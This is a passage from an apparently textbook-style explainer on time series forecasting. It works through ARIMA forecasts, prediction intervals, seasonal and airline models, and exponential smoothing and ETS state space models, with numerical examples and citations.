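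Take ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ = 0.5 and no constant, and apply it to the six values 100, 104, 103, 108, 110, 109. The coefficient is an illustration, not an estimate. Multiplying out (1 − 0.5B)(1 − B) gives the equation from the earlier unit root example:

$$y_t=1.5y_{t-1}-0.5y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$$

The last two observations are 110 and 109, so the forecasts are:

$$\hat y_7=1.5(109)-0.5(110)=108.5$$

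$$\hat y_8=1.5(108.5)-0.5(109)=108.25$$

$$\hat y_9=1.5(108.25)-0.5(108.5)=108.125$$

The forecasts approach 108 because the predicted changes add up to −1 in the long run. The last change was −1, and the model halves it at every step, so the next three predicted changes are −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. Adding these to 109 one after another gives the same three forecasts. Summing the predicted changes reverses the differencing, which is what "integrated" refers to in the model's name. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter by Cryer and Chan, shows that the two methods always agree because differencing is a linear operation.

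A model with a moving average term also needs residuals. Here is ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −0.5 on the same data:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t-0.5\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Each one-step forecast is the previous observation minus half the previous residual. If we set the residual for the first observation to zero, the calculation runs as follows:

| Time | Observation | Forecast made one step earlier | Residual |
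|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 103 | 102 | 1 |
| 4 | 108 | 102.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 110 | 105.25 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 109 | 107.625 | 1.375 |

The forecast for the seventh value is 109 − 0.5 × 1.375, or 108.31. All later forecasts are the same, because both innovations in the equation are then in the future and are set to zero. Simple exponential smoothing produces the same forecasts. The starting residual of zero was arbitrary, but a value of 2 would have lowered the final forecast by only 0.03, since the model is invertible and halves the effect at each step.

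Stationary models behave differently at long horizons. Cryer and Chan fit an AR(1) model to a colour measurement from an industrial process, with φ = 0.5705 and a mean of 74.33. The last observation is 67, which is 7.33 below the mean. Each further step multiplies this gap by 0.5705:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=74.33+0.5705^h(67-74.33)$$

The forecasts are 70.1 one step ahead, 71.9 two steps ahead, 73.9 five steps ahead and 74.3 ten steps ahead. By then the last observation has almost no influence, and the model is forecasting the mean.

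### How the constant and d set the long-run forecast

At long horizons, the constant c and the number of differences d determine the shape of the forecasts:

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | Zero | A level | A straight line |
| c ≠ 0 | The mean | A straight line | A quadratic curve |

Forecasts of the differenced series settle at its mean. Each round of summing then turns zero into a constant, a constant into a line, and a line into a quadratic. With d = 1, the slope of the line is the average change, c/(1 − φ₁ − … − φ<sub>p</sub>), rather than the constant c.

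Adding a constant of c = 0.9 to the ARIMA(1,1,0) example makes the model's average change 1.8, as in the data. The forecasts become 109.4, 110.5 and 111.95, and after that they rise by nearly 1.8 a step. Twenty steps ahead, the forecast is 142 with the constant and 108 without it. Few other choices in the model affect the forecast at that horizon as much as whether to include a constant.

Cryer and Chan advise leaving the constant out of a differenced model unless the average change is clearly different from zero. The five changes here average 1.8, with a standard error of about 1.24, so an average this far from zero could easily be due to chance.

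A constant with d = 2 is worse, because the forecasts then curve away at an increasing rate. The second differences of the six values are −5, 6, −3 and −3, with an average of −1.25. An ARIMA(0,2,0) model with that constant forecasts 30 at ten steps ahead and −174 at twenty. Without it, the model continues the last change of −1 and forecasts 99 and 89. The straight line may well be wrong too, but the effect of a small error in its slope grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square. The R package fable, used in OTexts, does not allow a constant when d = 2.

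### Forecast variance and prediction intervals

To find the variance of a forecast, we rewrite the model so that the future value depends only on innovations and on what is known at time T. For an AR(1) model without a constant, substituting the equation into itself gives:

$$y_{T+3}=\varepsilon_{T+3}+\phi\varepsilon_{T+2}+\phi^2\varepsilon_{T+1}+\phi^3y_T$$

The last term is the forecast, so the other three are the forecast error. The same substitution works for any ARIMA model and gives an error of the form:

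$$y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}=\varepsilon_{T+h}+\psi_1\varepsilon_{T+h-1}+\dots+\psi_{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}$$

The psi weight $\psi_j$ is the effect that a shock still has j steps later, which is φ<sup>j</sup> for an AR(1) model and 1 for a random walk. The innovations are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², so the variances of the terms simply add up:

$$\text{Var}(y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h})=\sigma^2(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2)$$

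If the innovations are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the forecast error variance. For every ARIMA model, the one-step-ahead interval is the forecast ±1.96σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the innovations.

In the ARIMA(1,1,0) example, the recursion without its innovations gives the psi weights 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A shock of 1 raises the current value by 1, the next change by 0.5, the change after that by 0.25, and eventually the level by 2. The table compares how the standard deviation of the forecast error grows, as a multiple of σ:

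| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0), φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 3.13 | 5.77 | 13.9 |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | 1 | 2.24 | 5.48 | 19.6 | 207 |

With d = 0, the psi weights shrink towards zero fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, so the interval levels off at the width that matches the series' variance. In the colour example, the interval is ±9.8 one step ahead, ±11.2 two steps ahead and ±11.9 from about the tenth step on. With d = 1, the weights normally settle at a nonzero value, so the variance keeps growing. With d = 2, the weights grow, and at long horizons the interval is often too wide to be useful.

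The autoregressive coefficient also affects how quickly forecast uncertainty grows. Gu calculates that with φ = 0.8, the standard deviation of an ARIMA(1,1,0) model's forecast error is 6.6 times as large at six steps as at one, compared with 2.4 times for a random walk. The extra terms can affect the intervals far more than the forecasts. In an OTexts example, the ARIMA(3,1,0) forecasts for the Central African Republic's exports look very similar to those of a random walk, but the prediction intervals are much narrower.

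Psi weights also make forecasts easy to update. Suppose the seventh value is 112, which is 3.5 above the ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast. The forecast for the eighth value rises by 1.5 × 3.5, from 108.25 to 113.5, and the forecast for the ninth by 1.75 × 3.5, from 108.125 to 114.25. Running the recursion again from 109 and 112 gives the same forecasts.

ARIMA prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because the formula accounts only for error from the innovations. Hitchcock's *Forecasting and Time Series* points out that σ² and the psi weights are also estimates. OTexts adds that the formula ignores the chance that the forecaster has chosen the wrong p and q, and assumes that past patterns will continue. Non-normal residuals can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. Resampling the residuals deals with non-normality, but not with the other problems.

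How much this matters depends on the length of the series. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes and checked how often nominal 80% intervals contained the true values. Averaged over the processes, coverage for the classical methods was below 80% with 24 observations and at least 80% with 96 or more. AutoARIMA, a program that chooses the orders p, d and q automatically, had an average coverage of 79.4% over all lengths.

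That average makes the intervals look better calibrated than they were, because intervals that were too wide on some processes offset intervals that were too narrow on others. In a typical combination of process and length, AutoARIMA's coverage was 6.6 percentage points away from 80%. When the level of a series had jumped earlier, the intervals of every classical method contained at least 96.6% of the true values, because the jump inflated the estimated variance.

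Having to choose the orders also increases forecast error. For three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues found that AutoARIMA's errors were 10% to 14% larger than those of an ARIMA model that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients.

### Estimating the coefficients

Software usually estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. If the innovations are normal, the likelihood depends on the one-step forecast errors and their variances, so the method is close to minimising the sum of squared residuals. When the model has moving average terms, no formula gives the best values, so the program starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients until the likelihood stops rising. It calculates the likelihood for each set of coefficients with the Kalman filter, which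 produces each one-step forecast and its variance in turn.

The starting guess normally comes from a simpler method, the conditional sum of squares, which sets the unknown early innovations to zero and minimises the squares of the remaining residuals. For ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant on the six values, we can do this by hand. The changes are 4, −1, 5, 2 and −1. Regressing each on the one before gives:

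$$\hat\phi=\frac{(-1)(4)+(5)(-1)+(2)(5)+(-1)(2)}{4^2+(-1)^2+5^2+2^2}=\frac{-1}{46}=-0.02$$

Maximum likelihood, which also uses the information in the first change, gives −0.025. Either estimate gives a forecast practically equal to the naive one, 109. With only five changes, though, the standard error of the φ estimate is roughly 0.45, so the 0.5 in the worked example is plausible.

The likelihood may have several peaks, so the search can also stop at one that isn't the highest. Wheeler and Ionides simulated 36,000 datasets from ARMA models with up to three terms of each kind, and fitted models with the correct orders using R's standard function. Restarting the search from random coefficients found a higher likelihood in 20.8% of cases, and in 55.1% for the largest models with only 50 observations. The standard routine in Python's statsmodels uses the same approach as R's function. The restarts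 took an average of 0.6 seconds per dataset, so they are worth using on a single series, though the total time becomes substantial for 100,000 series.

Wheeler and Ionides measured likelihood, not forecast accuracy, so these failures may often have little effect on the forecasts. The failures can still change which model a program selects, because a poorly fitted model gets a worse score than it would at its maximum likelihood. In some cases, a larger model even gets a lower likelihood than a smaller one that it contains, which is impossible if the program has found both maxima.

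### Seasonal ARIMA and the airline model

A seasonal model adds terms at multiples of the seasonal period m. In ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)<sub>m</sub>, the capital letters count the seasonal autoregressive terms, seasonal differences and seasonal moving average terms. The seasonal factors multiply the ordinary ones:

$$(1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p)(1-\Phi_1B^m-\dots-\Phi_PB^{Pm})(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^Dy_t$$
$$=c+(1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q)(1+\Theta_1B^m+\dots+\Theta_QB^{Qm})\varepsilon_t$$

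The simplest seasonal case is ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)<sub>m</sub> without a constant, which gives the seasonal naive forecast. Nau insists on a seasonal difference when the seasonal pattern is strong and stable, because otherwise the pattern fades from the long-term forecasts. For example, if last December was 20 above the mean, a monthly model with no differencing and Φ₁ = 0.5 as its only coefficient forecasts 10 above the mean for the next December and 5 above for the one after, with the gap halving each year.

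The best-known seasonal model is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)<sub>12</sub>, the airline model. Box and Jenkins used it for monthly totals of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. It has only two coefficients besides the variance. Written out with $y_t$ alone on the left, it is:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+y_{t-12}-y_{t-13}+\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}+\Theta\varepsilon_{t-12}+\theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

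The first three terms on the right take last month's value and add the change between the same two months a year earlier. The terms after $\varepsilon_t$ correct for recent errors and errors a year ago. The product θΘ appears at lag 13 because the factors multiply, so that term needs no separate coefficient.

SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* fits the model to the logarithms of the passenger data by maximum likelihood. SAS, like Nau and many textbooks, writes moving average terms with minus signs, so its reported coefficients of 0.402 and 0.557 become θ = −0.402 and Θ = −0.557 in the notation used here. Mixing up the two conventions reverses the corrections for the errors 1 and 12 months back.

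Suppose a similar series had 380 thousand passengers last December, 390 thousand the following January and 400 thousand this December. Adding last year's December-to-January change in logarithms means multiplying by the same ratio, so the first three terms forecast 400 × 390 / 380, or about 411 thousand, for the coming January. Suppose also that this December was about 5% above its forecast, while last winter's forecasts were exact. The model treats about 40% of this error as temporary and lowers the January forecast by 2%, to 402 thousand.

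The estimated standard deviation of the innovations is 0.037 in logarithms, so the 95% interval one month ahead runs from about 7% below the forecast to 7.5% above it. About 60% of each shock stays in the level, giving it a weight of 0.598 in each of the next eleven months. This widens the interval to between −15% and +17% at twelve months. By then part of each shock also enters the seasonal pattern, and at 24 months the interval is −24% to +31%.

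The two differences together have the same long-run effect as d = 2, so the forecasts follow a straight line with a seasonal pattern around it. Adding a constant would make the trend quadratic, so Nau recommends leaving it out whenever d + D = 2. A common alternative for monthly data is ARIMA(p,0,0)(0,1,1)<sub>12</sub> with a constant, which assumes a fixed annual trend, whereas the airline model lets the trend change.

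The airline model suits many series because, after one ordinary and one seasonal difference, the autocorrelations at lag 1 and at the seasonal lag are often negative, and the model has a moving average term for each. But it has only one seasonal coefficient. In *New ARIMA Models for Seasonal Time Series*, Aston, Findley and colleagues relax this restriction by splitting the seasonal pattern into cycles that repeat one to six times a year and using one coefficient for some cycles and another for the rest.

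## Exponential smoothing and the ETS models

Exponential smoothing works on the original series, whereas a forecaster using ARIMA first makes the series stationary. It keeps a running estimate of the current level and, where necessary, of the slope and the seasonal pattern, and corrects these estimates after each new observation.

According to Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2005), Robert Brown first used the method in the Second World War to track submarines for the US Navy. In the 1950s he applied it to the demand for spare parts, and the Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems because it required less data storage than moving averages. Winters (1960) wrote *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* for similar users, who needed weekly or monthly forecasts for tens of thousands of products. In the simplest form of the method, a firm stores only the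 latest forecast for each product and combines it with the newest sales figure to make the next forecast.

### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing suits a series with no trend or seasonal pattern. Let $\ell_t$ be the estimated level after observation t, and let α be the smoothing parameter, usually between 0 and 1. We can write the method as a weighted average of past observations, as an update of the level, or as a correction for the latest error:

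$$\hat y_{T+1}=\alpha y_T+\alpha(1-\alpha)y_{T-1}+\alpha(1-\alpha)^2y_{T-2}+\dots$$

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}$$

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha e_t,\qquad e_t=y_t-\ell_{t-1}$$

The last two differ only in how we arrange the terms. To get the weighted average, we substitute the level update into itself:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+\alpha(1-\alpha)y_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)^2\ell_{t-2}$$

Repeating this back to the start of the data leaves a weight of (1 − α)<sup>T</sup> on the starting level, $\ell_0$. The weights fall by the same factor at each step into the past, which is why the smoothing is "exponential". For six observations they are:

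| Weight on | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| One step earlier | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Three steps earlier | 0.102 | 0.063 |
| Four steps earlier | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| Five steps earlier | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| Starting level | 0.262 | 0.016 |

After six observations, the starting level still has a larger weight than any single observation if α = 0.2, but it has very little weight if α = 0.5.

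When α = 1, the level is always the latest observation, so the method gives the naive forecast. As α approaches 0, the level stops moving and every forecast equals the starting level. If the forecaster chooses that starting level by least squares, the result is the mean forecast. Simple exponential smoothing therefore ranges between the naive and mean forecasts from the first section. Winters recommends a small α when the mean of the series changes slowly and a larger one when it changes quickly, though not so large that the forecasts follow every random movement.

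On the six values 100, 104, 103, 108, 110 and 109, with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100, the method gives the same forecasts as the ARIMA(0,1,1) example in the previous section. The second observation, for instance, is 4 too high, and half of that error goes into the level, which rises to 102. After the sixth observation the level is 108.3125, and the weighted average gives the same figure:

$$0.5(109)+0.25(110)+0.125(108)+\dots=108.3125$$

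This is the forecast for the seventh value and for every later one, because the method has no slope to extend.

All five errors after the first observation were positive, which often happens when a series trends upward. On a straight line that rises by b per step, the level rises at the same rate only when the correction αe equals b, so the forecasts settle at b/α below the data. With a slope of 1.8, they settle 3.6 too low for α = 0.5 and 9 too low for α = 0.2.

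Forecasters usually choose α by minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. For the six values, this sum is 71.7 at α = 0.5 and 47.0 at α = 1, and the minimum is at about α = 0.99, so the fitted forecast is almost identical to the naive one. A high α is not unusual in real data. *Exponential smoothing*, a set of course slides from the University of New Mexico, reports an estimate of 0.84 for Algeria's annual exports as a share of GDP. When exports fell from 46.2% of GDP in 1961 to 19.8% in 1962, the level fell from 45.1 to 23.8.

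### Holt's trend and the damped trend

Charles Holt added a second running estimate, the slope $b_t$. The level update now starts from the previous level plus the previous slope, and the slope has an update of its own:

$$\ell_t=(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})+\alpha y_t$$

$$b_t=(1-\beta^*)b_{t-1}+\beta^*(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})$$

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+hb_t$$

The new slope is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the old slope. The error-correction form is shorter, with $e_t=y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1}$ and β = αβ*:

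$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t \qquad\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\beta e_t$$

Some publications and software report β and others report β*, so a reader comparing trend parameters needs to check which one each source uses. Here β is the share of the latest error added to the slope.

For the six values, take α = 0.5, β = 0.1, a starting level of 98 and a starting slope of 2, which makes the first forecast exactly right. The calculation then runs as follows:

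| Time | Observation | Forecast | Error | New level | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 104 | 102.00 | 2.00 | 103.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 103 | 105.20 | −2.20 | 104.10 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 108 | 106.08 | 1.92 | 107.04 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 110 | 109.21 | 0.79 | 109.61 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 109 | 111.86 | −2.86 | 110.43 | 1.97 |

The errors now have mixed signs. With the final level and slope rounded to 110 and 2, Holt's method forecasts 112, 114 and 116 for the next three values and 150 for the value 20 steps ahead.

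Few series keep growing at the same rate for that long. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, noted that forecasts from linear trends often overshot the data at long horizons, and they added a damping parameter φ that shrinks the slope at every step. (The letter φ also stands for autoregressive coefficients, and the two have a similar effect, since each makes something fade by a constant factor.) The equations become:

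$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1}+\alpha e_t \qquad\qquad b_t=\phi b_{t-1}+\beta e_t$$

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)b_t$$

The error $e_t$ is now $y_t-\ell_{t-1}-\phi b_{t-1}$. With a level of 110, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.8, the forecast increments are 1.6, 1.28 and 1.024, so the forecasts are:

| Steps ahead | Undamped | Damped, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 111.6 |
| 2 | 114 | 112.88 |
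| 3 | 116 | 113.904 |
| Long run | No limit | 118 |

The limit is the level plus φ/(1 − φ) times the slope, here 110 + 4 × 2 = 118. The multiple rises quickly as φ approaches 1, from 4 at φ = 0.8 to 9 at φ = 0.9 and 49 at φ = 0.98. Software commonly restricts φ to between 0.8 and 0.98 to prevent numerical difficulties, according to the University of New Mexico slides. At φ = 0.98, a damped trend is hard to tell from a straight line over an ordinary horizon, since twelve steps add 10.5 times the slope, compared with 12 times for a straight line.

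Setting φ = 0 removes the trend from the forecasts and leaves simple smoothing, and φ = 1 gives Holt's method. A value above 1 makes the trend accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie thought was probably dangerous in an automatic system. They argued that fitting φ to each series would keep strong trends nearly straight and damp erratic ones. In a sample of 111 series, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the fitted φ was below 1 for only about 20% of the yearly series, compared with more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones. Damped trends later did well in forecasting competitions.

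Damping can also make forecasts less accurate. The New Mexico slides fit three methods to Australia's population up to 2010 and test them on the following years. The root mean squared error was 0.15 million for Holt's method, 0.21 million for the damped trend and 1.63 million for simple smoothing. Australia's population kept growing steadily, so even slight damping (φ = 0.98) made the forecasts too low.

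The literature contains two versions of the damped trend. Gardner points out that an early version of the ETS framework began damping at the second step rather than the first. In the example above, that version would forecast 112, 113.6 and 114.88, with a limit of 120. Gardner saw no statistical reason for the delay.

### Holt–Winters seasonality

The Holt–Winters method adds one seasonal estimate for each season of the cycle, so monthly data need twelve. In the additive version, the seasonal effect is an amount to add, such as 20 units every December. In the multiplicative version it is a factor, such as 1.2. Let $s_t$ be the seasonal estimate after observation t. The additive equations are:

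$$\ell_t=(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})+\alpha(y_t-s_{t-m})$$

$$s_t=(1-\gamma)s_{t-m}+\gamma(y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1})$$

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+hb_t+s$$

The multiplicative equations divide where the additive ones subtract:

$$\ell_t=(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})+\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}}$$

$$s_t=(1-\gamma)s_{t-m}+\gamma\frac{y_t}{\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}}$$

$$\hat y_{t+h}=(\ell_t+hb_t)\,s$$

In both forecasts, s is the latest estimate for the season being forecast. The slope update is the same as in Holt's method, and either version can have a damped trend.

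Suppose the level is 110, the slope is 2, and the coming quarter has a seasonal effect of +11.2 or a seasonal factor of 1.1. Both versions forecast 123.2. The observation turns out to be 128.2, which is 5 higher. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the estimates change as follows:

| | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| New level | 112 + 0.5 × 5 = 114.5 | 112 + 0.5 × 5 / 1.1 = 114.27 |
| New slope | 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.1 × 5 / 1.1 = 2.45 |
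| New seasonal estimate | 11.2 + 0.2 × 5 = 12.2 | 1.1 + 0.2 × 5 / 112 = 1.109 |

The two versions give similar forecasts as long as the level stays near its current value. If the level doubles, the additive version still adds about 12 in this quarter, while the multiplicative version adds about twice as much as before.

Winters thought that seasonal swings in sales were more often proportional to the level, and used the multiplicative version. The New Mexico slides include models of both kinds for monthly sales of corticosteroid drugs in Australia. The additive model has a fitted γ of 0.45. The multiplicative model, which has a damped trend, has a γ of 0.0001, so its seasonal pattern is practically fixed. Presumably the additive model has to keep revising its pattern because the swings grow with sales. It also fits the training data worse, with a root mean squared error of about 56,800, compared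 with 51,100 for the multiplicative model.

Leaving out the trend causes a similar problem. Winters warned that if forecasters apply a seasonal method without a trend to growing monthly sales, the twelve seasonal factors will start to add up to more than 12, because they absorb part of the growth.

The seasonal estimates can also drift from their intended average without any such mistake. They should add up to zero in the additive version and to m in the multiplicative one, but each observation updates only one of them. In the example, raising one quarterly effect by 1 makes the four effects add up to 1. Subtracting 0.25 from each effect and adding 0.25 to the level corrects this and leaves every forecast unchanged. Gardner warns against the common practice of adjusting the seasonal effects alone, because this biases the forecasts unless the forecaster does it in every period. The drift is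 usually small. In a test that Gardner cites, the uncorrected additive method gave components that were off by more than 5% in only 12 of 401 monthly series.

Textbooks often write the seasonal update with the new level $\ell_t$ in place of $\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}$. In the additive case, the forecasts are identical once γ is rescaled by 1 − α. In the multiplicative case they differ, but Gardner reports that the difference is small if all three smoothing parameters are below about 0.3.

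### From smoothing procedures to statistical models

The equations so far produce point forecasts and nothing else. For a prediction interval, we need to know how the errors behave. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* shows how little it takes to turn simple smoothing into a full statistical model. If we assume that the one-step errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², the error-correction form becomes:

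$$y_t=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t$$

The measurement equation describes the observation, and the state equation describes how the unobserved level changes. The same innovation $\varepsilon_t$ appears in both. An innovation of 10 raises the current observation by 10 and, with α = 0.5, permanently raises the level by 5.

Older models used separate random shocks for the observation and the level, so the best α depends on the relative size of the two. For example, if the shocks to the level have half the variance of the shocks to the observation, the best α is 0.5. These models become complicated with trends and seasonality, and Gardner notes that researchers had found none that corresponded to multiplicative seasonality. Ord, Koehler and Snyder solved this in 1997 by using a single shock, or innovation, throughout. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald show that,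 for seasonal data, the single-innovation model also allows a much larger range of parameter values than the standard model with separate shocks, and forecasts better when the seasonal pattern changes rapidly.

Johnston objected that the single-innovation version of simple smoothing was an estimation procedure, not a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that both versions are special cases of a more general state space model.

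The innovation can also be a relative error. With multiplicative errors, the measurement equation of simple smoothing becomes:

$$y_t=\ell_{t-1}(1+\varepsilon_t)$$

The level moves by a share α of the same relative error:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t)$$

If the level is 100 and the observation is 110, the innovation is 10 in the additive model and 0.10 in the multiplicative one. With α = 0.5, the new level is 105 in both. The two models give the same point forecasts if they have the same parameters and starting level. In practice, the forecasts differ a little because fitting the two models to the same data usually gives different parameters. Their prediction intervals differ even with the same parameters. If the level rises from 100 to 1,000, the standard deviation of the one-step error stays the same in the additive model and becomes ten times as large in the multiplicative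 one.

ETS labels give the types of error, trend and seasonality, in that order. Simple smoothing with additive errors is ETS(A,N,N), and Holt's method with additive errors is ETS(A,A,N). The equations for four members of the family are below. On the right of each equation, ℓ and b are the previous level and slope, and s is the seasonal estimate from one cycle earlier.

| Model | Observation | New level | New slope | New seasonal estimate |
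|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | ℓ + ε | ℓ + αε | | |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) | ℓ + φb + ε | ℓ + φb + αε | φb + βε | |
| ETS(A,A,A) | ℓ + b + s + ε | ℓ + b + αε | b + βε | s + γε |
| ETS(M,A,M) | (ℓ + b)s(1 + ε) | (ℓ + b)(1 + αε) | b + β(ℓ + b)ε | s(1 + γε) |

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) counts 30 ETS models, which combine five kinds of trend (none, additive, damped additive, multiplicative and damped multiplicative), three kinds of season and two kinds of error. A multiplicative trend grows by a percentage at each step instead of a fixed amount. The R function described in the paper leaves out multiplicative trends unless the user asks for them, and OTexts omits them entirely, leaving 18 models.

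### Numerically unstable combinations

Some of the 30 models have equations that divide by a state, and the state can come close to zero. In ETS(A,N,M), for example, the level update is:

$$\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\frac{\alpha\varepsilon_t}{s_{t-m}}$$

A product that sells almost nothing in July might have a level of 100 and a July factor of 0.02, which gives a July forecast of 2. If the shop sells 7, the error is 5, and with α = 0.5 the level rises by 125 to 225.

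Hyndman and Akram (2017), in *Some nonlinear exponential smoothing models are unstable*, showed that eleven of the 30 models have infinite forecast variance. The cause is the same division. When the divisor is a normally distributed quantity, values extremely close to zero are possible, and although they may be very unlikely, they produce such large results that the variance has no finite value. The table lists the error types that avoid the problem for each combination of trend and season:

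| Trend | No season | Additive season | Multiplicative season |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A or M (simple smoothing) | A or M | M only |
| Additive | A or M (Holt) | A or M (additive Holt–Winters) | M only (multiplicative Holt–Winters) |
| Damped additive | A or M (damped trend) | A or M | M only |
| Multiplicative | M only | Neither | M only |
| Damped multiplicative | M only | Neither | M only |

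Among models without a multiplicative trend, the unstable ones are ETS(A,N,M), ETS(A,A,M) and ETS(A,Ad,M). A forecaster who wants multiplicative seasonality should therefore also use multiplicative errors. Not all software enforces this. *ETS models*, in the documentation of the Python package statsmodels, lists every combination as available but warns that some are unstable.

Models with multiplicative errors are unsuitable for data with zeros or negative values. For such series, Hyndman and Khandakar allow only the six models with additive errors, no seasonality or additive seasonality, and either no trend, an additive trend or a damped additive trend.

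Even when the data are positive, a model with normally distributed errors can give negative values some probability. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008) observe in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data* that the most common time series in business cannot be negative. If a product's monthly sales have a level of 5 units and an error standard deviation of 3, ETS(A,N,N) gives a probability of about 5% that next month's sales are below zero. ETS(M,N,N) with a relative standard deviation of 60% gives the same probability. Fitting an additive model to the logarithms avoids the problem if the data contain no zeros.

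### Likelihood and starting states

To fit an ETS model, a program needs values for the smoothing parameters and for the states at time zero. For any trial set of values, it runs the recursion through the data, collects the innovations and calculates the likelihood. The innovations come straight out of the update equations, so the program does not need the Kalman filter that ARIMA software uses. Write $r_t$ for the factor that multiplies the innovation in the measurement equation, which is 1 for additive errors and the one-step forecast for multiplicative ones. Apart from a constant, −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood is:

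$$L^*=T\log\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t^2\Big)+2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log|r_t|$$

The program adjusts the parameters and starting states to minimize this quantity. With additive errors the second term is zero, so maximum likelihood amounts to least squares. With multiplicative errors, dividing by the forecast makes the errors numerically small, and the second term corrects for this.

For the six values with α = 1 and a starting level of 100, L* is 23.1 for ETS(A,N,N) and 23.3 for ETS(M,N,N). The two models give identical point forecasts, so measures such as MAE cannot distinguish them, but the likelihood can. The difference in L* is negligible here, as expected when all the values lie between 100 and 110. Programs such as AutoETS use a penalised version of the likelihood to choose among the forms.

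The starting states can outnumber the smoothing parameters. A monthly ETS(A,Ad,A) model has four parameters (α, β, γ and φ) and thirteen free starting states (a level, a slope and eleven seasonal effects). The twelfth seasonal effect is fixed because the twelve must add up to zero. Three years of data provide only 36 observations for estimating all seventeen values.

Before computers were fast enough to estimate the starting states together with the other parameters, forecasters set them by rules of thumb. Winters used the first three years of two seven-year monthly sales series. Gardner and McKenzie fitted a straight line to each series and took its intercept and slope. They also found that a poor rule could make forecasts much less accurate. In the M-competition, a 1982 comparison of methods on 1,001 series, the organisers had started Holt's method by forecasting backwards from the end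 of the data, which frequently produced negative initial forecasts. The method's mean absolute percentage error, averaged over all horizons, was 22.9%. With straight-line starting values, the average error fell to 18.1%, and the error at 18 steps ahead fell from 48.3% to 24.8%.

However, when Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tried different starting values and fitting criteria with three smoothing methods on the same 1,001 series, the choice did not affect out-of-sample accuracy, contrary to their expectations. In Gardner and McKenzie's comparison, the median percentage error over all horizons was 8.8% with either rule, so the large difference in the means probably came from a minority of series with extreme errors. This may explain why the two studies disagree. Hyndman and Khandakar recommend estimating the starting states along with the parameters, and report that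 this often improves the forecasts substantially.

### Admissible parameter ranges

The traditional restrictions keep every update a weighted average with positive weights:

$$0<\alpha<1,\qquad 0<\beta<\alpha,\qquad 0<\gamma<1-\alpha$$

The alternative is to require only invertibility, as for the moving average models in the previous section. The parameter values that satisfy it are called the admissible range. For ETS(A,N,N), the weights shrink whenever 1 − α is between −1 and 1, so α can be between 0 and 2. With α = 1.5, the weights are 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on. The forecast then goes beyond the latest observation in the direction of the last error, which makes sense if one rise tends to follow another.

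*Estimation and model selection*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the OTexts book, gives the admissible range for ETS(A,A,N) as 0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4 − 2α. This is much wider than the traditional range. When α = 0.5, for example, the upper limit on β is 3 instead of 0.5.

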